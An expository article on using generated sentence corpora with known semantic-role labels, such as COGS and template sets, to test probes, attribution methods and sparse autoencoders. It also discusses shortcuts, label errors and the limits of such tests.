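# Generated corpora with known semantic roles as tests of interpretability methods

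## Why generate sentences whose semantic roles are already known?

Interpretability research tries to determine what information a neural network's internal values carry and which parts of the input its output depends on. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so researchers have to infer from measurements whether it has learned, for instance, the difference between the subject of a sentence and the doer of an action. Ordinary text gives them little to check such an inference against. Some researchers therefore build a generated corpus, using a procedure that produces sentences from a grammar or a description of an event and records the correct analysis of each one. Because this analysis follows from how the sentences were made, researchers can use it as ground truth to score a method's findings.

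### Roles, frames and alternations

A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in the event a verb describes. The agent performs the action, and the theme, which many papers call the patient, is the person or thing acted on. The first three sentences below come from *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018), and the last one swaps the roles.

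| Sentence | First noun | Agent of "help" | Theme of "help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor helped the student. | professor | professor | student |
| The student was helped by the professor. | student | professor | student |
| The student that the professor helped was sleeping. | student | professor | student |
| The student helped the professor. | student | student | professor |

The active, passive and relative-clause sentences all describe the same act of helping, but someone who always took the first noun as the agent would get the passive and relative-clause sentences wrong. The reversed sentence has exactly the same words as the active one but describes a different event, so someone who looked only at which words occur could not tell the two apart.

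A verb's frame is the set of roles it takes and their positions in the sentence. Many verbs have several frames. McClelland and Kawamoto (1986), in *Mechanisms of Sentence Processing*, illustrate this with "break". The subject is the agent in "The boy broke the window", the instrument in "The rock broke the window", and the theme in "The window broke". Linguists call it an alternation when the same roles take different grammatical positions in different sentence patterns. Active and passive form one alternation. "The boy broke the window" and "The window broke" form another, since the window is the theme in both but moves from object to subject. McClelland and Kawamoto also warn that linguists have no universally accepted set of roles and do not always agree on which phrase fills which role, so a role label is certain only relative to a chosen scheme.

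### What the methods do

Inside a language model, each sentence becomes a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from those vectors. For example, it might receive the vector of a sentence together with a noun and a verb, and have to predict whether the noun is the agent of the verb. If it succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. But the model may not use the information, as Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) stress in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 papers on syntax in transformers, the dominant design for language models. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing an internal value while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Only 19% of the reviewed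 studies did this.

An attribution method scores how much each input word, or pair of words, contributed to a particular output. One simple method replaces a word with a neutral stand-in, called the baseline input, and measures how much the output changes. If a model has to name the helper in the passive sentence above, we might hope that "was" and "by" get high scores.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few active components, called latents. For an internal vector a, an encoder computes the latents f = σ(W(a − b) + c), where σ sets most of the values to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as â = Vf + b. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the offsets b and c to reduce the squared distance between a and â, while a penalty or a fixed cap keeps the number of active latents low. Researchers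 use this method because a model seems to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap. They hope that each latent isolates one feature, perhaps "this noun is an agent".

### The missing answer key

Suppose a method finds no trace of a rule in a model trained on natural text. This result is equally consistent with three explanations, which Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) list in *Transparency at the Source*: the model may have failed to learn the rule, the method may have missed it, or the researchers may have been wrong to assume that fluent English requires it.

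With semantic roles, the first explanation could be right. Graichen and colleagues collected scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired English sentences in which a model should give the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. The median model scored above 85% on every kind of agreement but below 75% on argument structure, the part of grammar that covers which phrases a verb takes and where they go. So a probe may fail to find agents because of a real gap in the model.

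Positive results can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attribution methods, probes and sparse autoencoders produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In its own small demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews are run through a randomly initialized BERT, an early transformer, and a probe on the resulting vectors still predicts their sentiment with some success. Running the same method on a randomized copy of the network catches some of these errors and seems like a minimum requirement, but it does not show what the right answer is for the trained network.

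For attribution methods and sparse autoencoders, the right answer on natural data is hard even to define. An image classifier may recognize a bird partly from the background, so outlining the bird does not give the true explanation of its decision. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which studies image attribution, calls the ground truth in real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined" and uses artificial images instead. Similarly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with a sparse autoencoder's latents.

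Known labels remove some of this doubt. In a generated corpus, the generator applied the rule, so nobody has to argue over whether the agent of a passive stands after "by". This removes much of the worry about the researchers' assumptions. If they also train a model on the corpus and it handles new sentences correctly, in a design where simpler cues would have produced wrong answers, a failure to learn becomes an unlikely explanation too. A fault in the method is then more likely, but not certain, because a network can reach the right answers without using the generator's rule.

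### Why natural text will not do

Linguists have labelled semantic roles in natural text by hand, and those labels could serve as an answer key. But a classifier can often predict the labels correctly from the wrong evidence.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) drew two random words from each of 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. They trained a classifier to predict which word came first, given vectors for both words and one vector for the whole sentence. In one condition, the sentence vector was a plain average of the word vectors, which cannot hold word order because it is the same whatever order the words are in. The classifier still reached 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

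Adi and colleagues then trained on the two words alone, without the sentence vector, and accuracy fell by only about 3 points. Roughly seventeen of the twenty points above chance thus came from the general tendency of some English words to precede others, not from the sentence under test. When they shuffled the words of the sentences at random, accuracy with the averaged vectors dropped to chance. The test was still useful for vectors from an LSTM, a network that processes words one after another. Accuracy with those vectors reached 91%, and removing them lowered it substantially. Without the extra experiments, the 70% would have looked like evidence that averaged vectors encode word order, which they cannot do.

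Ettinger and colleagues took this as a reason to generate their test sentences. On a set balanced so that the words alone would not reveal the answer, the averaged vectors scored 55.0% on word order and 51.3% on identifying the agent, against a chance level of 50%. They attributed the small excess on word order to a slight bias remaining in their choice of word pairs, so even a carefully generated set can contain some bias.

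Semantic roles are at least as open to shortcuts as word order. In "The ball was kicked by the boy", a reader needs no grammar to find the kicker, because balls do not kick. In "The chef was pushed by the painter", either person could have pushed the other, so only the syntax shows who did. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), who give both examples in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, suspect that corpora of natural text contain few reversible sentences like the second. In natural text, plausibility and word order mostly point to the same roles. McClelland and Kawamoto had to invent "The pencil kicked the cow" to make them conflict. Adult English speakers follow the word order and take the pencil to be the kicker. A probe that scores well on natural sentences may have learned only which nouns are likely to do which actions, and nothing about subjects and objects.

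### Two forerunners from the 1980s

Generated sentences with known roles are older than the interpretability methods they are now used to test. McClelland and Kawamoto built a network that assigned the phrases of a sentence to the roles of agent, patient, instrument and modifier. They generated their corpus by filling the slots of 19 templates, such as "The human broke the fragile_object with the breaker", from lists of words. The templates covered four verbs, and each had its own role assignment, so every generated sentence was already labeled. Their reason for using such a corpus still holds. The network's response to a new sentence depends strictly on its earlier experience, so anyone judging the response has to know exactly what that experience was.

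In *Learning and Applying Contextual Constraints in Sentence Comprehension*, St. John and McClelland (1988; journal version 1990) trained their Sentence Gestalt model on generated pairs of sentences and events. Their program first generated an event with an agent, an action, a patient and often an instrument and a place. It then generated a sentence about the event, which might omit some of these details or describe them vaguely ("Someone consumed the steak"). The program could produce 120 events and 22,645 sentence-event pairs. The network processed each sentence phrase by phrase, updating a single internal vector called the "sentence gestalt". The experimenters could query this vector with a role to get its filler, or with a filler to get its role. After 330,000 training sentences, the network had begun to process passive sentences correctly.

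The querying looks much like probing, but St. John and McClelland trained the whole network to answer these queries. Researchers today usually attach a probe afterwards to a model that learned only to predict words, to test whether that training alone led it to represent roles.

Work on the Sentence Gestalt model also showed that a generated corpus can contain the same shortcuts as a natural one. When the experimenters deleted all information about the position of the phrases, the network still assigned every role correctly in sentences like "The schoolgirl stirred the kool-aid with a spoon", because in the corpus only schoolgirls, not spoons or kool-aid, could stir. To make syntax matter, they had to include reversible events, such as a bus driver giving a rose to a teacher and the teacher giving one to the bus driver, and train the network on both versions equally often. Other behavior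 was just as easy to trace to the corpus. The network supplied a knife as the instrument when the bus driver drank iced tea, apparently because he so often ate with one in the training sentences.

### Three uses of a generated corpus

Researchers now use such corpora in three ways, which differ in what they take for granted and what they put to the test.

Generated sentences with known roles can test a model that someone else has already trained on ordinary text. Denning and colleagues did this with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". For each, they made a passive version with the same roles and an active version with the roles reversed, then compared the vectors that four models computed for them. The models included BERT, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the slightly larger Persimmon. Similarity between the vectors for whole sentences followed syntax rather than roles,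 unlike the judgments of human readers, and the researchers found little sign of roles in any subset of the hidden units. But some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked roles regardless of syntax. Even with the roles known, a study that examined only the sentence vectors might have concluded that the models do not extract roles at all.

Researchers can also train a small model from scratch on the corpus. Jumelet and Zuidema did so with sentences from a grammar they had induced from natural text. With this approach, researchers control all of the model's training data, and they can use the grammar's known probabilities to calculate how well a perfect model would predict. The drawback is that the model they study is not one that anybody uses.

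Generated corpora can also test the interpretability method itself, which is the main concern here. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) presents a way to measure how closely a network's vectors match the syntax trees of its input. Chrupała and Alishahi considered their intuitions about English too unreliable to judge the method by, given the complexity of the models and data, so they first applied it to networks that process arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), calculated modulo 10. One network learned to compute the value, one to predict the depth of the tree, and one to rewrite the expression with the operators in front. Each task calls for different information, and the method gave the expected pattern before they applied it to English. But that expectation assumes that networks discard information they don't need, and nothing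 forces a network that predicts depth to ignore which digits it receives.

Doing without a trained model can close that gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models, and uses Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark to check whether the usual scores track it. The benchmark consists of artificial vectors rather than sentences. Each vector mixes a few dozen of 16,384 predefined feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test: an autoencoder that fails where the features exist by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model, while success is much weaker evidence that it will. None of the five designs they trained recovered the features perfectly. One of them, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the vectors well without having learned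 the true features, so it would have looked like an improvement if judged by reconstruction alone.

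## How is a corpus built so that its role labels are certain?

Researchers generate sentences together with their role labels in two main ways. They can fill in a description of an event and turn it into a sentence, or generate the sentence with a grammar and derive its meaning from the rules applied.

Even when the labels are correct, a probe might predict them from a shortcut such as the position of the noun. To make the test a good one, researchers also have to design the corpus so that shortcuts fail.

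### From an event to a sentence

Ettinger and colleagues needed thousands of sentences in which they knew whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb, while the wording and structure varied. Their program works with event descriptions. Each description contains a verb, the nouns in its roles, any relative clauses attached to those nouns, and grammatical settings such as tense, voice and negation. The program gets from a request to a sentence in four steps:

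1. A researcher enters a partial event, such as "help" with "professor" as its agent, and leaves the rest open.
2. The program places the partial event in a structural template. One template has a main verb with an object, and a relative clause on one of the nouns. The partial event can go into the main clause or the relative clause.
3. The program fills the empty slots by going through the nouns and verbs in its vocabulary and the possible grammatical settings. It might choose "student" as the theme, "sleep" for the relative clause, negation and the passive voice.
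4. Grammar rules convert the completed description into words with the right endings: "The student who is sleeping was not helped by the professor."

The program can label the sentence without analyzing it because "professor" has been in the agent slot since the first step. Researchers can also prohibit a partial event, for example by requesting sentences that contain "professor" and "help" but in which the professor is not the helper. These sentences serve as negative examples for training a probe.

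The descriptions in Ettinger and colleagues' system include syntax so that each completed description corresponds to exactly one sentence. Abstract Meaning Representation, a common notation for sentence meaning, leaves syntax out, so a program that started from it would still have to choose between active and passive. The researchers also read large samples of the output to check that the sentences were grammatical and had the intended form.

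An event-first corpus can have perfect labels and still be useless for testing a probe. *Ensemble Kalman filter for uncertainty in human language comprehension* (2025) describes a corpus of 10,000 short, active sentences. The generator chooses an action, then one of four agents (man, woman, boy or girl), then one of 36 objects as the patient. This suits the paper's purpose of training a model of human comprehension, but a probe could identify the agent by detecting which noun refers to a person or which comes first.

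### From a grammar to a meaning formula

Kim and Linzen (2020) built *COGS* to test whether networks can translate English sentences into logical formulas when the test sentences combine familiar words and structures in new ways. They generated the sentences with a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. A program starts with the category "sentence", replaces it with the categories on the right-hand side of one of the rules, and keeps replacing categories until only words are left.

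Broad categories such as "noun phrase" and "verb" do not determine the roles. "The lake froze" and "The dog smiled" both consist of a noun phrase and a verb, but the lake is a theme, because something happens to it, while the dog is an agent. Linguists call verbs like "freeze" unaccusative and verbs like "smile" unergative. Kim and Linzen therefore put the two kinds of verb in different classes and added this information to the rules.

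The noun categories are just as detailed. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) gives the example NP_animate_dobj_noPP, which stands for an animate direct-object noun phrase with no prepositional phrase attached.

Once the rules have produced a sentence, its formula follows automatically. In the notation of COGS, "A girl ate the cake" becomes:

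`*cake(x₄); girl(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x₂ is the eating event, x₁ is the girl and x₄ is the cake. The last two parts of the formula label the girl as the agent and the cake as the theme. The asterisk marks a noun with "the". Naming the variables after word positions is one of the arbitrary details that *ReCOGS* (2023) examines.

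COGS has three role labels: agent, theme and recipient. They stay the same when the sentence pattern changes, so Liam is the recipient in both "The girl teleported Liam the cookie" and "The girl teleported the cookie to Liam".

Other researchers have converted the formulas into forms that suit their own methods. Yao and Koller extracted a role for each pair of a verb and its noun, which is the format a probe needs. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, turned each formula into a graph with labeled edges, such as an "agent" edge from "see" to "Ava". Yao and Koller also recovered the syntax tree of every sentence, which was possible because the grammar allows only one tree per sentence.

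The grammar's designers can also set how often each pattern occurs. Kim and Linzen gave every frame a probability of about 5%, except for sentences with an embedded clause ("Emma said that the cat danced"), which they raised to about 8% to match natural text. Within each class, word frequencies fall steeply from the most common word to the rarest, as in natural language. The vocabulary has 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs, compared with the 14 nouns and verbs that Ettinger and colleagues used. According to Kim and Linzen, the sentence types in the grammar account for 70–80% of the sentences in five collections of natural English.

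### A grammar small enough to check by hand

A toy grammar with three nouns and two verbs is enough to show how the labels arise:

- Sentence → Agent Verb Theme, with probability a
- Sentence → Theme "was" Verb "by" Agent, with probability 1 − a
- Agent → "the doctor", "the lawyer" or "the student", with probability 1/3 each
- Theme → "the doctor", "the lawyer" or "the student", with probability 1/3 each
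- Verb → "helped" or "followed", with probability 1/2 each

If the agent and the theme are the same noun, the program discards the sentence and generates another. This leaves six ordered pairs of nouns, which, with two verbs and two voices, make 24 sentences. Kim and Linzen also excluded sentences with repeated nouns.

Suppose the program picks the passive rule and then chooses "the student" as Theme, "followed" as Verb and "the doctor" as Agent. The sentence is "The student was followed by the doctor", and its formula in the notation of COGS is:

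`*student(x₁); *doctor(x₆); follow.theme(x₃, x₁) AND follow.agent(x₃, x₆)`

The doctor is the agent because the words "the doctor" replaced the category Agent. The same reasoning gives the labels of the other three sentences with these nouns and this verb:

| Sentence | Rule | Agent | Theme | Role of first noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed the student. | active | doctor | student | agent |
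| The student was followed by the doctor. | passive | doctor | student | theme |
| The student followed the doctor. | active | student | doctor | agent |
| The doctor was followed by the student. | passive | student | doctor | theme |

Replacing "followed" with "helped", or either noun with "lawyer", gives the remaining 20 sentences and their labels.

The value of a determines how useful a noun's position is for guessing its role. The rule "the first noun is the agent" holds in active sentences and fails in passive ones, so it is right in a share a of cases. We can also measure this in bits. If we pick one of the two nouns at random, without knowing where it stands, it is equally likely to be the agent or the theme, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. Once we know its position, the remaining uncertainty is

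H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a),

so position carries 1 − H(a) bits of information about role. With 90% active sentences, this is 0.53 bits. With 75% it falls to 0.19 bits, and with 50% it is zero. A corpus with only 10% active sentences is no better than one with 90%, because a probe can simply learn the opposite rule.

Even at a = 0.5, this grammar has a shortcut, because the word "by" and a noun's position together determine the noun's role. The first noun is the agent unless the sentence contains "by", in which case it is the theme. Position alone doesn't reveal the role, and neither does "by", since every passive sentence contains one agent and one theme. A probe that used only these two cues would always be right, and we could not tell it apart from one that used the structure of the sentence.

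Only more varied sentences can separate these possibilities. Ettinger and colleagues' corpus includes "the scientist that the professors met is dancing", where the theme of "met" comes first although there is no "by". It also includes "the doctors that helped the lawyers are being recommended by the student", where "by" is present but the agents of "helped", the doctors, come first.

### Fixed templates

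Researchers who need only a few sentence patterns can label each pattern once by hand and then change the words. Denning and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which a classifier had to decide whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. They realized that the classifier could succeed by combining noun order with the presence of "by". If the two sentences had different noun orders and only one had "by", the roles were the same.

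To prevent this, Denning and colleagues wrote sentences about giving in 12 structures. Each structure was active or passive, followed the pattern of "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and was either simple or in a form such as "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". In this last example, the man is the agent, but the woman comes first and there is no "by". Each structure appeared with both role assignments, which made 24 sentences per set and 1,200 in 50 sets. They trained each classifier on ten of the structures and tested it on the other two.

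Templates also suit questions about particular verbs. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) examines verbs such as "donate", which allows "She donated the paintings to the museum" but not "She donated the museum the paintings". COGS has no such verbs, because Kim and Linzen included only verbs of giving that allow both patterns. In the template study, each verb appears in five matched contexts, all in the simple past and differing in length by no more than about two words. The set is small enough for a person to read every sentence easily, yet one of the five subjects described as human agents is "the company".

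### Sentences written by a language model

A language model can write much more varied sentences than a template or a small grammar can, but nothing guarantees that they match the request. In *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models*, Morgan and Flinker (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for sentences with each of 476 verbs and told it to vary the syntax, but did not specify which structures to use. Among the roughly 61,500 sentences left after some cleaning, they found only 75 in which the verb was passive. In other sentences the requested verb was not used as a verb, as in "I never thought a party could turn so somber".

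Morgan and Flinker then had to work out the structure of each finished sentence, since no generator had recorded it. GPT-4o and an established parsing program gave the same analysis for only 45% of the sentences, and GPT-4o's analyses were closer to those of human linguists. But a corpus labeled this way loses the main advantage of generation, because its labels are again interpretations of finished sentences.

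A more reliable method is to tell the model which role to express. Cui and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Annotating FrameNet via Structure-Conditioned Language Generation*, did this with FrameNet, a database of sentences in which experts have marked semantic roles. They replaced the verb in a sentence with a related one, such as "disciplined" with "rewarded", and had a model rewrite phrases that might no longer fit. They gave the model the role of each phrase it had to write and, in some conditions, the type of situation. A separate classifier then checked the roles, and they discarded every sentence in which it found a mismatch.

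When GPT-4 received both pieces of information, the classifier found the requested role in 85% of cases. Human judges accepted 73% of the sentences before filtering and 82% of those that passed the filter. The other 18% still had a phrase that did not suit the verb or the role. The judges accepted all of the original FrameNet sentences.

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. In *Semantic-KG* (2025), language models wrote statements from small graphs of facts, an automatic step checked them, and an annotator found 99 of 100 correct and complete. But a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of a few percent, and the graphs contained facts rather than semantic roles.

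A good average can also hide a problem with one type of sentence. For *CxMP* (2026), people chose the more plausible continuation of automatically generated sentences. Their majority choice matched the intended answer in at least 97% of items for seven of the eight constructions, but in only 68% for the conative, as in "kicked at the ball". The generated sentences may have been poor, or the difference in meaning may be too subtle for most readers. Either way, researchers shouldn't treat the conative labels as equally certain.

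Checking that the sentences sound natural is also not enough, because a natural sentence can still have the wrong role label. People gave high ratings for grammar and meaning to most of the sentences that language models wrote for *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026), but those ratings do not show that the role labels are correct.

### Where wrong labels come from

Rule-based generators make mistakes too. Until a correction in September 2022, 50 test sentences in COGS had the wrong role label, so a network that gave the correct role would have been marked wrong. All 50 had an unaccusative verb and an animate subject with a prepositional phrase attached. In "The researcher in a room froze", for example, the formula made the researcher the agent of "froze" instead of the theme.

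Errors like this one are systematic, because a faulty rule produces the same mistake wherever it applies, whereas a tired annotator's mistakes are scattered. Systematic mistakes are easier to find and fix, but they are more harmful while they remain, because a network or probe can learn them as if they were part of the language.

Some labels follow the grammar but don't match how people would read the sentence. In "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table", COGS always places the bottle on the table, because its grammar attaches phrases like "on the table" to the noun just before them. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that readers will sometimes prefer another reading. Ava is the agent and the ball is the theme either way, but the readings can differ in which words belong to the theme.

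The choice of role scheme also affects which results can be compared across corpora. When a man gives a woman some milk, Denning and colleagues call the woman the patient, while in COGS she would be the recipient and the milk would be the theme. Results for "patients" in the two corpora would therefore be about different things.

| Method | Source of the label | Typical error | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
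| Event first | the role slot in the event description | a fault in the rules that write the sentence | sentences only as varied as the templates and vocabulary |
| Grammar first | the rules that produced the sentence | a fault in a rule or in the conversion to formulas | odd combinations of nouns and verbs |
| Fixed templates | a person who labels each pattern once | a word that doesn't suit the pattern | few structures |
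| Language model | the instructions to the model | a sentence that doesn't follow the instructions | needs checking, by people or by another model |

### Balance and held-out combinations

The simplest way to prevent shortcuts is to balance the corpus. If each noun is the agent as often as the theme, and each role occurs equally often in each position, a probe can't succeed by learning that doctors are usually agents or that agents usually come first. COGS is partly balanced for position, because its grammar generates active sentences with an object and passives with a "by" phrase with roughly equal probability.

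Balancing a corpus makes it unnatural. English speakers use far more active sentences than passive ones, so a model trained on ordinary text is tested on proportions that differ from those in its training data. The corpus also grows quickly with each factor, since every noun has to appear in both roles, with every verb and in every structure. And as the toy grammar shows, balancing single cues does not balance combinations of cues, such as position plus "by".

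A probe might also memorize word pairs. If it is trained on many sentences in which the professor helps someone, it might learn to answer "yes" whenever it receives "professor" and "help". Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept certain noun-verb pairs out of the 4,000 training items and used them only in the 1,000-item test set.

Every word still had to occur in training, because the probe received each noun and verb as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identified the word. The probe cannot use this code to infer anything about a word that was missing from training. The test therefore shows whether the probe can handle new pairs of familiar words, but not whether it can handle new words.

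COGS applies the idea of held-out combinations on a larger scale. Kim and Linzen sampled 30,000 sentences and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for an ordinary test. They added 155 further training examples: 140 single words with their meanings, and 15 examples that introduce the words they wanted to test. Then they used separate grammars to generate 1,000 sentences for each of 21 gaps, or combinations that the training set lacks. These are a few of them:

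| Gap | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to object | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Active to passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Agent to theme | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |
| Modifier on object to modifier on subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |

The cobra sentence is especially useful for studying roles because a network must use the verb to label "cobra" correctly. In training, "cobra" is always an agent, and in the test it is the subject again, so a network that relied only on the word or its position would wrongly label it an agent.

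The networks that Kim and Linzen trained got 96–99% of the ordinary test sentences right, but only 16–35% of the sentences that filled a gap, partly because they had seen many of the critical words in just one example. With 100 examples instead, the transformer's accuracy rose from 35% to 63%.

In 18 of the 21 gaps in COGS, only the combination of word and structure is new. Weißenhorn and colleagues argue that handling these 18 requires little more than filling in fixed templates, and that the three gaps with new structures are the real test. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) added 17 more structural gaps. Existing models had come close to a perfect score on COGS, but transformers reached at most 40.6% on the new cases. So a high score on held-out data may only mean that the held-out combinations were easy.

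Kim and Linzen can keep "hedgehog" out of object position in their own training set, but if a model was pretrained on ordinary text, that text probably included sentences about people who like hedgehogs. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that the scores of pretrained models fell sharply when researchers replaced the critical words with ones that had not occurred in pretraining, while models trained from scratch were unaffected. This suggests that earlier exposure had inflated the scores, though some of the drop may have occurred because a pretrained model has no useful vector for a word that was absent from its pretraining data. Held-out combinations are therefore most convincing when researchers control all of a model's training data.

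### Checks with vectors that lack the answer

Balance and held-out pairs are meant to prevent shortcuts, but researchers also need to check for any that remain. Ettinger and colleagues ran their probe on vectors that could not contain the answer. If the probe still beat chance, the corpus had to contain a shortcut, and they could change the sentences to remove it.

One such check uses averaged word vectors, which don't encode word order. A probe that identifies agents from them must rely on which words appear, perhaps because some nouns are agents more often than others. Ettinger and colleagues got near-chance results on agents with this check, so their choice of words carried almost no information about the agent.

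The check is easy to run, but it can't detect a shortcut that depends on word order. Suppose that 90% of the sentences from the toy grammar are active. A probe given averaged vectors still can't distinguish the doctor from the student, so it scores 50% and the corpus seems to be fine. A probe given vectors that preserve word order can score 90% by labeling the first noun as the agent. Researchers who use this check still have to balance positions separately.

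Ettinger and colleagues also repeated each experiment twice with random vectors. They first replaced the sentence vectors, to test whether the noun and the verb are enough to predict the answer. Then they replaced the codes for the noun and the verb, to test whether the sentence alone is enough, as it could be if, for example, most questions about passive sentences had the answer "no". Accuracy was at chance both times. Like the averaged vectors, random vectors cannot reveal whether the probe uses a shortcut based on word order.

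The same kind of check gave a less reassuring result for COGS. Yao and Koller trained a probe to predict roles from the internal vectors of BART, a pretrained model. For the 18 categories without new structures, the probe got every role right in 100% of sentences. With random vectors of the same size, it still got every role right in 90%. Yao and Koller conclude that the probe fails without BART's vectors. This is reasonable for sentences such as "The cake on the table burned", where accuracy fell from 82% to 25%, but in the 18 categories without new structures, most of the probe's success depended little on BART. Without the comparison to random vectors, the 100% score would have looked like strong evidence that BART represents roles.

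### Making every role plausible

None of these measures stops a model from ruling out implausible agents, such as a ball that kicks a boy. Ettinger and colleagues solved this by using only nouns that refer to people and verbs that can take any of these nouns in any role.

This leaves only a very narrow part of English. A corpus about people following, helping and meeting each other has no knives that cut or windows that break, so it can't show whether a model handles instruments or the alternation between "The boy broke the window" and "The window broke". Even when every noun refers to a person, a model trained on ordinary text may expect a doctor to help a student more often than a student helps a doctor, so researchers still need to include both versions.

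For COGS, Kim and Linzen chose a wider vocabulary and accepted some strange sentences, such as "Charlie worshipped the cake". A simple PCFG has no good way to avoid them. As Jumelet and Zuidema explain, a rule that combines any noun phrase with any verb phrase can't express that dogs are more likely to bark than cats. COGS has separate categories for animate and inanimate nouns, but its grammar doesn't require the theme of "eat" to be edible.

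Kim and Linzen expect this to be harmless for networks trained only on COGS, which have no other information about what people eat, but warn that it could cause problems for pretrained models. The distinction between animate and inanimate nouns also reintroduces a shortcut. Because only animate nouns can be the subject of verbs like "smile", a network can learn that cakes and tables are unlikely agents and use that instead of sentence structure.

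## Does knowing the rule behind the data reveal the rule inside the model?

A generated corpus determines the right answer for every sentence, but not how a model arrives at it. In the toy grammar of doctors, lawyers and students, every passive contains both "was" and "by". Suppose we train a network to name the agent and it learns to use only "by". It never makes a mistake on these sentences, so we can't tell from its answers that it ignores "was".

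We run an attribution method on this network, and it gives "by" a high score and "was" a score of zero. If we use the grammar as the answer key and expect both words to matter, we will count this result as wrong, although it describes the network correctly. Another method might give both words high scores in any network because they are short and common, and it would then match the grammar while describing this network incorrectly.

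The rule that generated the data and the rule that the model follows are therefore separate things. Known labels give researchers the first, while an interpretability method is supposed to find the second. There are four main ways to connect them:

| Approach | What researchers do | What they learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box model | train a network to perfect accuracy on data meant to defeat simpler cues | which cues the network must use, if the data really defeat the others | how the network combines the cues |
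| White-box model | set the weights by hand or compile them from a program | the whole computation | whether a method works equally well on trained networks |
| Specified circuit | train a network to follow a given computation | which component carries out which step | what happens inside each component |
| Intervention | change internal values in a trained network | whether the output changes as predicted | whether a different explanation predicts the same change |

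### More than one rule fits the training sentences

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, examined the COGS sentences, without training a network, to find which distinctions a learner has to ignore before the test sentences follow from the training sentences. They described each sentence as a set of positions, such as "agent" or "noun attached to the theme with 'on'", and the words that fill them. A test sentence counts as covered if some training sentence has the same set of positions and each word in the test sentence has occurred in the same position in training.

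If the learner keeps every distinction, the training data cover only 26% of the test sentences. They cover most sentences that put a familiar verb in a new frame, but none that put a noun in a new role, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog" when "hedgehog" appeared in training only as an agent. Coverage of these sentences rises to at least 99.8% if the learner ignores how deeply a phrase is embedded and assumes that any noun that can be an agent can also be a theme or a recipient.

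The training sentences don't require that assumption, though it is sensible for English. A learner that concluded that hedgehogs can only be agents would fit them equally well. Wu, Manning and Potts make a similar point in *ReCOGS* about phrases like "the cake on the plate", which appear in the training set only as objects. Since many languages treat subjects and objects differently, a learner could reasonably infer that such phrases can't be subjects. Maeda and colleagues chose by hand which distinctions to ignore, so their figures show which assumptions would be enough, not which ones a network makes.

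### Does perfect accuracy force a network to use the grammar?

Grey-box tests depend on the idea that a network can't get everything right without the intended rule. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) make the strong claim that to reach perfect accuracy, "a model must rely solely on the grammatical rules that underlie the language". They trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from copies with a single error, until the networks classified every training and test string correctly.

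For the simplest language, knowing the rule behind the data nearly reveals the rule inside the model. A string is well-formed if its first two symbols are the same, and the corrupted copies change one of those two, as when "aabcb" becomes "cabcb". The later symbols are random, so a network that is always right has to use the first two. This justifies scoring an attribution method by whether it links those two symbols. But we still don't know whether the network compares them or has memorized the three allowed pairs, "aa", "bb" and "cc".

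The claim fails for their second language, which consists of properly nested round and square brackets. To make an incorrect string, Jumelet and Zuidema replace one bracket with any other. But a well-formed string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]", and replacing a single bracket breaks at least one of these equalities. A network could reach 100% accuracy by counting the four symbols and ignoring their order, even though it would also wrongly accept ")(" and "([)]".

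The networks may not have counted brackets, but accuracy can't rule it out. Using the attribution methods to rule it out would be circular, since the experiment is meant to test those methods. The test would be much stronger if it included incorrect strings like "([)]", which have the right counts but the wrong nesting.

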